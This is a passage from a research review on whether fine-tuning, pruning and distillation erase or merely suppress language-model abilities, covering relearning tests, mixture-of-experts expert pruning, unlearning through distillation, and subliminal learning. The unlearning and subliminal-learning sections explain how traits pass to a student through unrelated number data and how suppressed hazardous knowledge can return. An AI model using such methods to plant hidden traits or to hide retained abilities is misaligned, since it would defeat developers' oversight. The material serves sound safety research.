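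Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations in the model's fifth-to-last layer. The probes worked about as well after random training as before it, even on tasks where the model's answers had become random. The information was therefore still largely readable inside the model despite its low scores.

The probes learned from labelled examples of the same tasks, so their accuracy doesn't show exactly how much of each skill the model had kept. The comparison over time is more useful, because the same kind of probe showed little change. The training was also fairly light, with at most 1,000 examples per task in the main experiments. The results therefore show that answers can become random before the information disappears, but not that the information would survive much longer training.

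### Learning another model's style

In other experiments from 2026, researchers trained several language models on other models' answers to everyday requests. The models mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice general knowledge questions. But some became much worse at MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and at harder olympiad problems, both of which usually require long reasoning.

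Imitating a weaker model could explain only some of this, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were stronger. The researchers' preferred explanation is that the training made the models adopt an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they couldn't use well. Training on lists of numbers from another model, which left little room to copy its style, did much less harm.

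To test whether the ability was gone, researchers retrained the damaged models on ordinary chat answers that the same models had written before the damaging training. A small number of these answers usually restored most of the lost performance in mathematics. The retraining did give the models outside information, because the answers showed their earlier style, but it didn't give them solutions to the test problems. Starting a damaged model's answer with some of the original model's words also helped.

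In another experiment, they labelled half of the training examples "mode A" and the other half "mode B", and used the other model's answers only in mode B. The trained model then did badly in mode B but kept its ability in mode A. The same weights could still solve the problems, so training had suppressed the ability rather than removed it. This might also help explain Chen and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting, since it does not force the model into an unfamiliar style.

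Recovery was sometimes incomplete. Allowing up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed but did not close the gap between one damaged Qwen model and its original. RL on olympiad problems helped only some models. Most experiments used LoRA, but some changed all the original weights. In those, retraining fully restored the Qwen models but left a Llama model with 70 billion weights somewhat impaired.

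Unrelated training can restore something that researchers deliberately tried to erase. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that a network recovered an "erased" logical clause when it was fine-tuned on other clauses. The relevant weights moved almost directly back towards their values before the erasure, which suggests that a systematic link between the clauses, rather than random changes, restored the missing one.

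### Facts that return without being taught again

Palit and colleagues found a case in which the training that hid a set of facts later brought them back. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on invented biographies. They split the possible answers for each kind of fact, such as home town, into two groups, then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group.

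The model soon stopped recalling facts whose answers were in the first group. As it learned the new people's details, many of the old facts returned, although they never appeared in the fine-tuning data. With further training, the model slowly lost them again.

The temporary loss happens because questions about different people have a lot in common. In the researchers' simplified model, learning about the new people moves the internal state for every old fact at a rate of

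−α × the average slope for the new facts

where α measures how much the questions share. All the old facts move together, in a direction that favours the second group of answers.

Suppose the model gives Boston a score of 9, Denver 6 and Madrid 4 for a person from Boston. Madrid is in the second group, and fine-tuning raises that whole group by 7 points. Madrid now has the highest score, 11, but Boston is still ahead of Denver. The model still has the fact, and subtracting the shared 7 points makes Boston the top answer again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change, the sudden collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

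The old facts can return because the model rescales its internal signals to a fixed size. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the part of each signal that distinguishes one person from another. This helps at first, because that part leads to wrong answers about the new people. Once the model has learned the new people's details, the shift makes its answers worse, so training reverses it. But changes specific to individual facts keep building up, and these cause the slower, more lasting loss.

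The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. As in the small model, its recall of old facts collapsed and then partly recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but it did not recover when the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful.

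Even that steady decline was mostly suppression. The changes training makes to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. When Palit and colleagues removed the strongest pattern from the changes to each matrix, the model recalled most of the missing old facts. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest pattern also lowered recall of the new facts, but it did more than reverse the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited one with equal accuracy on the new facts.

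In the small transformer, larger step sizes made the temporary collapse deeper. Some of the damage Joshi and colleagues prevented by taking smaller steps may therefore have been reversible. But the OLMo experiments used only one model, and the new answers were chosen to differ from the old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning data may not produce such a clean collapse or recovery.

### Repairs that use outside information

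Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, also repaired models by editing the changes that fine-tuning had made. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks and tested each resulting model on nine others. Scores fell by at least 3 percentage points in 30 of the 126 comparisons and rose by at least 3 in 55. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%.

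The repair method assumes that the strongest patterns in the weight changes carry the new task and that the many weak ones are mostly noise. It keeps only the patterns whose singular value is above a threshold, about 2.86 times the median for a square matrix, and adds them to the original weights. This recovered 80.9% of the lost performance on average, and 87.6% of the loss on GSM8K, which implies a GSM8K score of about 82%. The repaired models kept 97.3% of the fine-tuned models' performance on the new tasks, so learning those tasks did not require most of the damage.

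The repair is useful evidence because it recovered lost performance while keeping most of the new learning. Undoing every change would also recover all the lost performance, but only by restoring the original model. Because the repair uses the original weights, it does not show that the missing abilities survived in the fine-tuned weights.

The results of the two weight-editing methods also seem to conflict on where the damage is. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest pattern, while Abro and Tahir kept the strongest patterns and removed the weak ones. Both results could be right, because learning many similar facts may produce one large shared shift, while training on other tasks may leave more scattered damage. If the scattered changes have erased something, restoring the original weights can still bring it back.

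In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the fine-tuned weights unchanged and added a small network that corrects the model's internal signal just before it answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks. For nine of these tasks, they trained corrections on labelled questions about general subjects. Another network learned from those corrections how to generate one for a model fine-tuned on any of the other three tasks.

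The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general tests. The fine-tuned models already had about 82% of the original score before the repair, so the repair recovered only part of what had been lost. The table shows average scores for the three held-out tasks and Llama's results on three harder tests after it learned to classify legal texts.

| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Share of loss recovered |
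|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, average of 15 tests | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 77% |
| Llama, average of 15 tests | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 50% |
| Llama, mathematics (MATH) | 19.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 54% |
| Llama, programming (HumanEval) | 36.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 40% |
| Llama, programming (MBPP) | 47.6 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 37% |

Some of the improvement probably came from the labelled questions rather than from recovered abilities. On one multiple-choice test, Qwen scored 51.4% originally, 59.9% after fine-tuning on reading comprehension and 70.4% after the repair. The repaired model scored well above the original, so the repair cannot have only restored lost abilities.

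The programming results are harder to explain this way. The added network has only about 10 million weights, which is probably too small to write working programs by itself. It must have relied heavily on programming ability that remained in the main model, even though that model's own score had fallen to zero.

The missing part of Llama's performance may have been erased, or the correction may have been too limited to restore it, since the correction was designed without any training on that fine-tuned model. Measuring the relearning ratio for programming would be a better test.

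## Can pruning cut a narrow model out of a general one?

Unlike fine-tuning, pruning deletes weights, neurons or larger parts of a trained model, usually to make it cheaper to run. It is also a direct way to test the premise that an ability uses none of the same parts of the model as the task. If so, a developer should be able to delete the parts used for Roman history and have a smaller model that codes just as well.

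### Choosing what to delete

To prune a model for one task, a developer first decides what counts as a part, such as a neuron together with its incoming and outgoing weights. The developer then deletes one part at a time, runs the model on examples of the wanted task, and records how much the loss changes. For a part *g*, this gives

ablation score = | average loss with *g* − average loss without *g* |

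The developer removes the parts with the lowest scores and usually retrains what remains for a short time on the wanted task.

Testing every part separately takes too long in a large model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, therefore also used an estimate based on the slopes that gradient descent calculates anyway:

attribution score = | Σ slope × (0 − weight) |

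The sum covers all the weights in *g*. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, so multiplying the weight's distance from zero by the slope predicts the change in loss. One set of slopes is enough to score every part.

The prediction can be badly wrong, because the slope changes as the weight moves. In the two-weight model from earlier, the loss on code was ½(w₁ − 1)². Suppose training has brought w₁ to 0.9. Deleting w₁ raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.5, so its ablation score is 0.495. The slope at 0.9 is −0.1, so the attribution score of w₁ is only 0.09. If w₁ were exactly 1, the slope and the attribution score would both be zero, even though deleting w₁ would raise the loss from 0 to 0.5.

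Michaud and colleagues compared the logarithms of the two scores in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The correlation was 0.80 for neurons, but only 0.05 for the dimensions of the signal that passes from layer to layer. For those dimensions, the score that takes less compute is almost useless for predicting the effect of deletion.

Both scores also measure each part separately. If two neurons do the same job, deleting either one changes little, so both get low scores even though deleting the pair would do serious damage. The brief retraining can repair some of these mistakes.

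### Does a narrow skill need broad training?

Training a narrow model from scratch, so that it never learns the unwanted abilities, fails on an artificial task built by Michaud and colleagues. The task is based on parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each input has 64 ordinary bits and four control bits, and each control bit has its own group of four ordinary bits. When one control bit is on, the network has to give the parity of that bit's group. When all four are on, it has to give the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

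The researchers trained small networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. When the data contained the four simple tasks as well as the composite one, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 networks learned it, although they saw at least as many examples of it.

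The likely reason is that a network can build the composite answer out of the simple ones. Suppose the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones. Two of those counts are odd, so the total, 10, is even. A network that already computes the four parities only has to combine four values, while one that starts with the composite task has to find the right 16 bits all at once and gets almost no useful signal from finding a few of them.

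Networks with two hidden layers could compute the simple parities in the first layer and combine them in the second. As this explanation predicts, networks with one hidden layer did worse. Only 19 of 40 learned the composite task, or 16 of 40 when the researchers widened the layer to give the network about as many weights as the deeper ones. But even these networks learned faster when the data included the simple tasks, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

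If a developer left the simple parities out of training as irrelevant, the network would never learn the composite one. If the network computes the simple parities on the way to its answer, pruning couldn't remove them afterwards without damaging the composite skill, because the skills don't use separate machinery.

It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and point out that developers can train a self-driving car without a large body of text. The extra tasks that helped were components of the target task. Coding probably has components a developer would not think to include, such as following an explanation in English, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that Roman history is one of them.

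### Unrelated skills in the same neurons

In a further experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on six simple parities of three bits each and two unrelated composite tasks. Task A combined the first three parities and task B the other three. The two composites depended on different bits, so learning one did not help with the other.

The researchers then tried to keep A and remove B. When they deleted the neurons with the lowest scores for A, the network's accuracy on A soon fell. Another 1,000 steps of training on A restored it, even after much heavier pruning. That is too little training to learn A from nothing, so the pruned network must have kept some of its machinery for A.

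They pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore A to 98% accuracy, then tested B. In many networks, a little retraining also restored part of B, but in others B was gone. The result depended heavily on the network's initial random weights, and some neurons mattered for both A and B.

So two abilities can be unrelated as tasks and still share neurons. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping them in separate neurons. This differs from the sharing in the first experiment, because here A doesn't depend on anything B computes.

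The researchers confirmed this by separating the two with a group lasso penalty. They continued training on A alone, with the loss

total loss = loss on A + λ × Σ √(sum of squared weights in the neuron)

where the outer sum covers all the neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5λ to the loss. If its weights shrink to 0.3 and 0.4, it adds 0.5λ, but the penalty still pulls it towards zero with the same force. Weight decay behaves differently, since its pull weakens as a weight shrinks and never quite finishes the job. Under the group lasso, a neuron survives only if task A pushes back hard enough.

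After 10,000 steps with λ = 0.001, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing A, and they could not recover B at any level of pruning. Here, the kind of cost-sensitive optimisation that Drexler described did remove an unrelated skill. However, it needed an explicit penalty for every neuron in use, and it worked in a small network with two cleanly separable skills. The attempts to recover B were also too brief to fully measure *N*(back)/*N*(new).

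### Pruning for digits and for Python

Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with other ways of making a small, specialised network. They started with a network that had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They wanted a smaller one, for even digits only, with at least 97% accuracy. For a given number of neurons, pruning needed fewer examples than either training a small network from scratch or distillation, in which a small network learns to match the outputs of a larger one. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only heavily pruned networks consistently reached 97%.

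The researchers pruned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, for the task of predicting the text of Python files. Its loss rose quickly as they deleted neurons but fell again after a little more training on Python. Using the group lasso first made the model easier to prune, but pruning and retraining without it was more efficient overall. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned models did better than both models trained from scratch and models distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers present this comparison as tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each size. The pruned models also benefited from Llama's original pretraining, so only a developer who already has a general model can get this advantage.

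Surprisingly, they found that the choice of neurons hardly mattered after retraining. They pruned one copy of Llama using attribution scores and another at random, deleting half the neurons and a fifth of the signal dimensions in each. The targeted copy did better at first, but the random copy caught up during retraining. After 5,365 steps, the targeted copy had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the random copy was at 1.301.

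If Llama's Python ability was located in particular neurons, random pruning should have destroyed about half of them while targeted pruning spared them. The two methods performed almost equally well, which suggests that the ability is spread widely through the model. But the attribution scores may have failed to identify the right parts. This is quite likely for the signal dimensions, where the scores hardly matched the effect of deletion. The retraining may also have been long enough to hide a real difference. Michaud and colleagues say that a more sophisticated method might separate skills better.

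The digit networks and the pruned language models were tested only on the narrow task. The Python models may have lost their knowledge of Roman history, or they may have been smaller general models with a little extra training in Python. The experiments show that pruning is an efficient way to get a small model that is good at one thing, but they don't show whether that model is bad at everything else.

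### Deleting whole experts

A mixture of experts looks easier to cut cleanly, because it already consists of separate sub-networks, called experts. In each layer, a small network called the router picks a few experts for each token and gives each of them a number, called a gate. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its gate and adds up the results. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model with about 30 billion weights, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token.

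Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, introduced a simple way to choose which ones to delete. They run the model on calibration data, a sample of text that stands in for the work the model will do, and calculate for each expert

score = average of (gate × size of the expert's output)

over only those tokens for which the router chose that expert. They then delete the lowest-scoring experts in every layer, with no retraining.

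Taking the average protects specialised experts. Suppose the router picks one expert for 1,000 tokens, with an average contribution of 0.2, and another for 10 tokens, with an average of 2. Their total contributions are 200 and 20, so a method based on totals would delete the rarely used expert. REAP gives it the higher score and keeps it. But the score reflects only the calibration data. If that data is all code, an expert that matters for Roman history will be kept only if it also scores well on code.

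The table shows how Qwen3-30B-A3B performed with different calibration data. The coding figure is an average over programming tests, and the multiple-choice figure covers eight tests of knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning.

| Experts deleted | Calibration data | Coding | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| 25% | code | 55.1% | 66.5% |
| 25% | web text | 50.8% | 70.2% |
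| 50% | code | 54.1% | 50.3% |
| 50% | web text | 21.7% | 58.0% |

With half its experts removed, the model calibrated on code lost less than two points in coding but almost 22 in multiple choice. Guessing would score about 34% on these multiple-choice tests, so the model kept only about 42% of its advantage over guessing. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, its score fell from 77.9% to 49.6%. Calibrating on web text instead prevented some of the multiple-choice loss but cut the coding score by more than half. The abilities the model lost therefore depended on the calibration text, even though that text did not change the weights of the remaining experts.

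The choice of calibration data made an even bigger difference with another pruning method, which adds up the sizes of each expert's outputs without factoring in the gates. With a quarter of the experts deleted, the model scored 55.4% in coding and 60.3% in multiple choice when the calibration data was code. When it was web text, the model scored zero in coding and 71.3% in multiple choice, nearly as much as the original.

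A score of zero may not mean that a model has completely lost the ability to program. Lasby and colleagues report that several models calibrated on web text could not write coherent answers at all. The code data was also in a chat format, unlike ordinary web text, so pruning on web text may have removed experts that the model needed to answer a user in any subject. The fall in multiple-choice scores after calibration on code is better evidence that pruning weakened particular abilities, because those tests only compare the probabilities that a model gives to the options, and a model can pass them without being able to write.

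### Which abilities the calibration data protects

In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that using code as calibration data for pruning does not necessarily protect every coding ability. They used REAP to delete 30% of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, changing only the calibration data between runs. The HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks both ask for short Python programs.

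| Calibration data | HumanEval | MBPP | Hard mathematics | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mixture | 71.3% | 14.8% | 53.9% | 88.3% | 81.1% |
| Code only | 66.5% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 89.1% | 79.6% |
| Mathematics only | 72.0% | 26.4% | 56.0% | 89.6% | 80.4% |
| Web text | 28.1% | 52.4% | 29.7% | 89.8% | 82.7% |

Switching from the mixture to code alone raised the MBPP score from 14.8% to 51.6%, but lowered the HumanEval score from 71.3% to 66.5%. Web text gave the best result on MBPP and by far the worst on HumanEval. A model that had lost its ability to write short programs should do badly on both, so some of these differences must come from something narrower than that, perhaps the way each test presents problems or the answer format it requires. Each row also comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

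The choice of calibration data hardly affected general knowledge, and the best and worst scores were only about three points apart. Pruning this model on code alone would therefore have been a poor way to remove unrelated knowledge, such as Roman history. Benazir and colleagues also found large differences between models. Pruning an older 30-billion-weight Qwen model by 28% lowered its MMLU score from 84.7% to 74.2%, while pruning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 25% lowered its score only from 86.6% to 84.7%.

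Choosing the surviving experts more carefully can also help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, pick them one at a time and recalculate the value of the rest after each choice. Let R be the part of the layer's original output that the chosen experts don't yet reproduce, and V the contribution of a candidate. Adding the candidate reduces the squared error by

gain = 2 × (R · V) − |V|²

where R · V is large when the candidate points in the missing direction. Suppose three experts contribute 3, −3 and 1 to a layer whose output is a single number. The total is 1. A method that keeps the largest contribution would choose 3 or −3 and get the output badly wrong. The gains are −3, −15 and 1, so the new method keeps the third expert and reproduces the output exactly.

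Li and colleagues deleted half the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they used Wikipedia text as calibration data, the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 89.1% to 53.1%. With the same amount of mathematical text, it scored 89.8%, slightly above the original. With code, it scored 89.6% on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 93.3% originally. REAP did almost as well on both tests with the same calibration data, so the choice of data mattered far more here than the choice of pruning method.

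The model could evidently do school mathematics without half its experts, which supports the idea that large parts of it are irrelevant to any one task. However, Li and colleagues do not report how the versions calibrated on mathematics or code did in other subjects, so these results do not show how much ability, if any, those versions lost there.

They also tried deleting 60% of the experts, again with Wikipedia text. The MMLU score dropped to 23.5%, no better than guessing. On WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to, the pruned model scored 70.5%, within a fraction of a point of the original. A model pruned to the same number of experts by a rival method scored 37.5% on MMLU but only 63.0% on WinoGrande. A smaller model has to lose some ability, but which one depends partly on how the developer chooses the experts.

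### Losses within the wanted task

Benchmarks can make pruning look safer than it is, because a typical test covers only part of what users want. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested pruned models on five jobs at Hostinger, a web-hosting company. They calibrated REAP on real conversations from those jobs, so the pruning was supposed to protect the models' ability to do all five. The table gives each original model's score and the change after pruning, in points out of 100. Nemotron is a recent NVIDIA model about the same size as the Qwen model.

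| Job | Qwen3-30B | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | Nemotron | 25% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting mentions of colours or fonts | 98.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 96.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Extracting brand names | 64.8 | +3.9 | +4.2 | 49.8 | −4.0 | −21.1 |
| Categorising products | 81.7 | −1.0 | −6.7 | 68.2 | −3.0 | −11.3 |
| Describing a web domain | 93.5 | −13.0 | −22.2 | 58.8 | −5.9 | −22.0 |
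| Writing email templates | 70.2 | +0.9 | −25.0 | 12.8 | +0.2 | −9.8 |

The Qwen model with half its experts classified text nearly as well as the original but was much worse at writing. Its gain on brand names is less impressive than it looks, because the original model too often answered that there was no brand, and every test example contained one.

Most of the loss on email templates came from broken output. A template scored zero if, for instance, its code was invalid or its layout did not fit a phone. The share that passed all such checks fell from 88.7% to 59.2%. The pruned model also got stuck repeating itself until it hit the length limit in 102 of 2,000 answers, compared with 6 for the original. But its ability to write a decent marketing email largely survived, as the average score of templates that passed the checks fell only from 79.2 to 76.5.

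The domain descriptions had to be in the customer's language. After pruning removed half of the Qwen model's experts, its pass rate fell from 98.2% to 96.8% in English and from 92.6% to 66.0% in other languages. Some answers began in English then switched, as in "This dominio es". At least 68% of the calibration text was English, so pruning may have removed experts that the model needed for other languages. But the prompt contained the opening in English, so the gap may also reflect answers that failed to translate it, a mistake that English answers can't make. In most of the other jobs, pruning hurt English and non-English answers about equally.

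Other evidence is mixed. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a study in which pruning on English text alone worked well across seven languages, and their own earlier work, in which it weakened a model's Lithuanian. They also cite a finding that pruning harms under-represented languages first.

Sara Hooker and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Pruning barely changed their networks' overall accuracy but disproportionately harmed performance on rare and unusual images. A developer who checks only the average score on the wanted task can therefore miss damage to its less common cases. Pruning may remove the model's ability to handle those cases before it removes some of the abilities that the task does not need.

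### How selective is pruning?

Deleting an expert destroys its weights, but an ability that drops after pruning may not be erased. Other experts may hold enough of it for a little training to bring it back, as happened with task B in many of the parity networks. The studies of expert pruning discussed here did not test whether retraining would do this. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a study in which pruned models could still pick out the right answer in a multiple-choice test but failed to produce it themselves for 12% of English questions and 34% to 50% of questions in other languages. In these cases, at least part of the loss was suppression.

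Halving a very large model for the sake of coding does not have to remove most of its unrelated ability. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a coding model with 480 billion weights, and its average coding score fell from 63.6% to 61.9%. Its multiple-choice score fell from 75.0% to 69.2%, so it kept about 86% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 42% for the 30-billion-weight model. Kimi-K2, with about a trillion weights, kept 69%. Size may not be the only reason these two models kept more, because the researchers used far more calibration text for them, and it included examples of using software tools as well as plain code.

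Michaud and colleagues ask what a general model's intelligence consists of. If it is a large collection of separate mechanisms, each for its own kind of task, developers should be able to copy out the ones they want. If it comes from a single general method, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be much harder to make. The evidence from pruning experts falls somewhere in between. Pruning calibrated on code does harm other abilities more, so the mechanisms are partly separate. But they are also shared or duplicated enough that much of the knowledge survives the removal of half the experts, so a developer who wants to remove an ability can't assume that pruning for something else will do it.

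## What does a distilled model inherit from its teacher?

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it costs less to run. Pruning needed less data than distillation in Michaud and colleagues' narrow models, but a distilled student can have any size or design. Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights, so each of the student's abilities comes from the teacher's outputs or from the student's own earlier training.

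### Learning from probabilities

A language model gives each possible next token a score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. Suppose the teacher is given "The emperor after Trajan was" and assigns scores of 6 to Hadrian, 4 to Nerva and 2 to Nero. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At T = 2 they are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student can learn more easily from the ranking of the wrong answers. Nerva is a better wrong answer than Nero because he was the emperor before Trajan, which a student that saw only the word "Hadrian" would not learn.

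In the standard version, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student minimises

loss = T² × average KL(teacher, student)

over every position in the training text. The factor T² makes up for the smaller slopes at high temperatures. Developers often skip the probabilities and simply fine-tune the student on text that the teacher has written. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, this pursues the same objective on average. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, compared the two and found that matching probabilities lowered the loss faster but led to similar accuracy.

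Distillation trains the student only on texts that the developer chooses. If the student starts from random weights and all the prompts are about code, the training data will contain almost no information about Roman history, so the student won't learn it, however much the teacher knows. A pretrained student may already know Roman history. In that case, distillation is a form of fine-tuning and can cause forgetting in the same ways as other fine-tuning.

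### A fresh student of a suppressed teacher

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used fresh student models to remove an unwanted ability. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They also trained an identical model on the English alone, which let them measure *N*(new), the amount of training needed to learn Korean for the first time.

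The researchers first trained the bilingual model and a student with random initial weights to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. The two then behaved almost identically. But when the researchers trained both on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, the formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the student, which learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model had retained a suppressed ability in Korean that the student lacked, although this difference was not visible in their outputs before the Korean training.

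Developers who want to remove an ability rarely have a teacher that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues made substitutes by suppressing the ability with existing methods. One of these, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads Korean, while keeping its predictions for English. A hundred training steps raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to as much as 12.4, about what random guessing among 256,000 tokens would give, and hardly changed the loss on English. The suppressed model relearned Korean quickly, but a fresh student distilled from it relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

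Half of the text used for this distillation was Korean. The student was trained on a great deal of it but learned almost no Korean, because the teacher's probabilities were spread evenly across tokens and so contained no information about which token came next. The choice of prompts therefore matters only if the teacher's responses to them contain information the student can learn from.

The relearning test was fairly demanding, because the researchers tried ten step sizes and always counted the one that brought the ability back fastest. They repeated the experiment with a model of 300 million weights, keeping addition and subtraction and removing multiplication and division. In that experiment, distillation helped least when the teacher had been suppressed badly. That teacher still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right and only 62% of the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the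 MaxEnt teacher. A student can also inherit a teacher's damage. *DUET* (2026) reports that distilling from a teacher whose unlearning had gone too far substantially reduced the student's general knowledge.

Distilling into a fresh student took as many training steps as the original pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues started the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

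student = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the student is the suppressed model, and when α and β are both 1, it is a newly initialised model. Larger values of α slowed relearning but required more distillation to restore the wanted abilities. At its strongest setting, the method produced a student as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

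The results were weaker when the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. The method slowed relearning but lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they trained this model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining used. That is plausible, but the strong evidence so far covers only small models and abilities that are easy to tell apart.

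### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can inherit a trait from its teacher even when the outputs it is trained on seem unrelated to that trait, so choosing harmless outputs does not always let a developer control what the student inherits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then fine-tuned a student on the lists. The student became much more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

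A student trained on numbers written by a teacher that preferred owls picked up that preference when both came from the same base model, but not when, for instance, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. A model with two weights can show why the starting point matters. Suppose both weights begin at zero, the preference for owls is w₁, and one of the scores used in writing numbers is w₁ + w₂. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its w₁ to 0.1, which raises its number score to 0.1. The student also starts with both weights at zero and trains only to match that number score. Both weights affect the score equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.05. The student now has half of the teacher's preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers.

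In a real network, the slopes depend on the starting weights. A student with different starting weights might have a number score of w₂ − w₁. Training it to match the same 0.1 would then lower w₁ to −0.05 and reduce its preference for owls.

The general argument is similar. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and J the slopes of the model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs on those prompts change by JΔ. A student at the same starting point that takes one gradient step to reproduce this change moves its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

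Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. Unless the teacher's change has no effect at all on the number prompts, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about.

This holds only for a small step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far away. The theorem also does not prove that shared starting weights are necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether they are in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, by passing animal preferences through number lists between small Pythia models, which have published variants with different starting weights and orders of training data. Across many combinations of settings, they counted how often a student was more likely to name the target animal than every control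 student was.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, although they made the effect much stronger in these models. Part of the signal was just how often each number appeared. Replacing the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models.

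Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher instructed to love wolves. At one setting, wolves appeared in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standard introduction as in training, but in only 12.9% without that introduction. The original model's rate was 8.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the title of Nief and Fu's paper is probably too strong.

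A love of owls is a disposition, since any competent language model can name an owl and the training changes only how often it does. But the argument from shared weights also applies to capabilities, because it concerns the direction in which the weights move, regardless of the effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an early experiment with handwritten digits in which the student copied only some meaningless extra outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), this was enough for the student to acquire the teacher's ability to classify digits.

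*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can also pass on part of a capability. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to spelling. Training another copy of the model on those answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. Nemotron, a student from a different model family, scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, about the same as its control (9.3%), although direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

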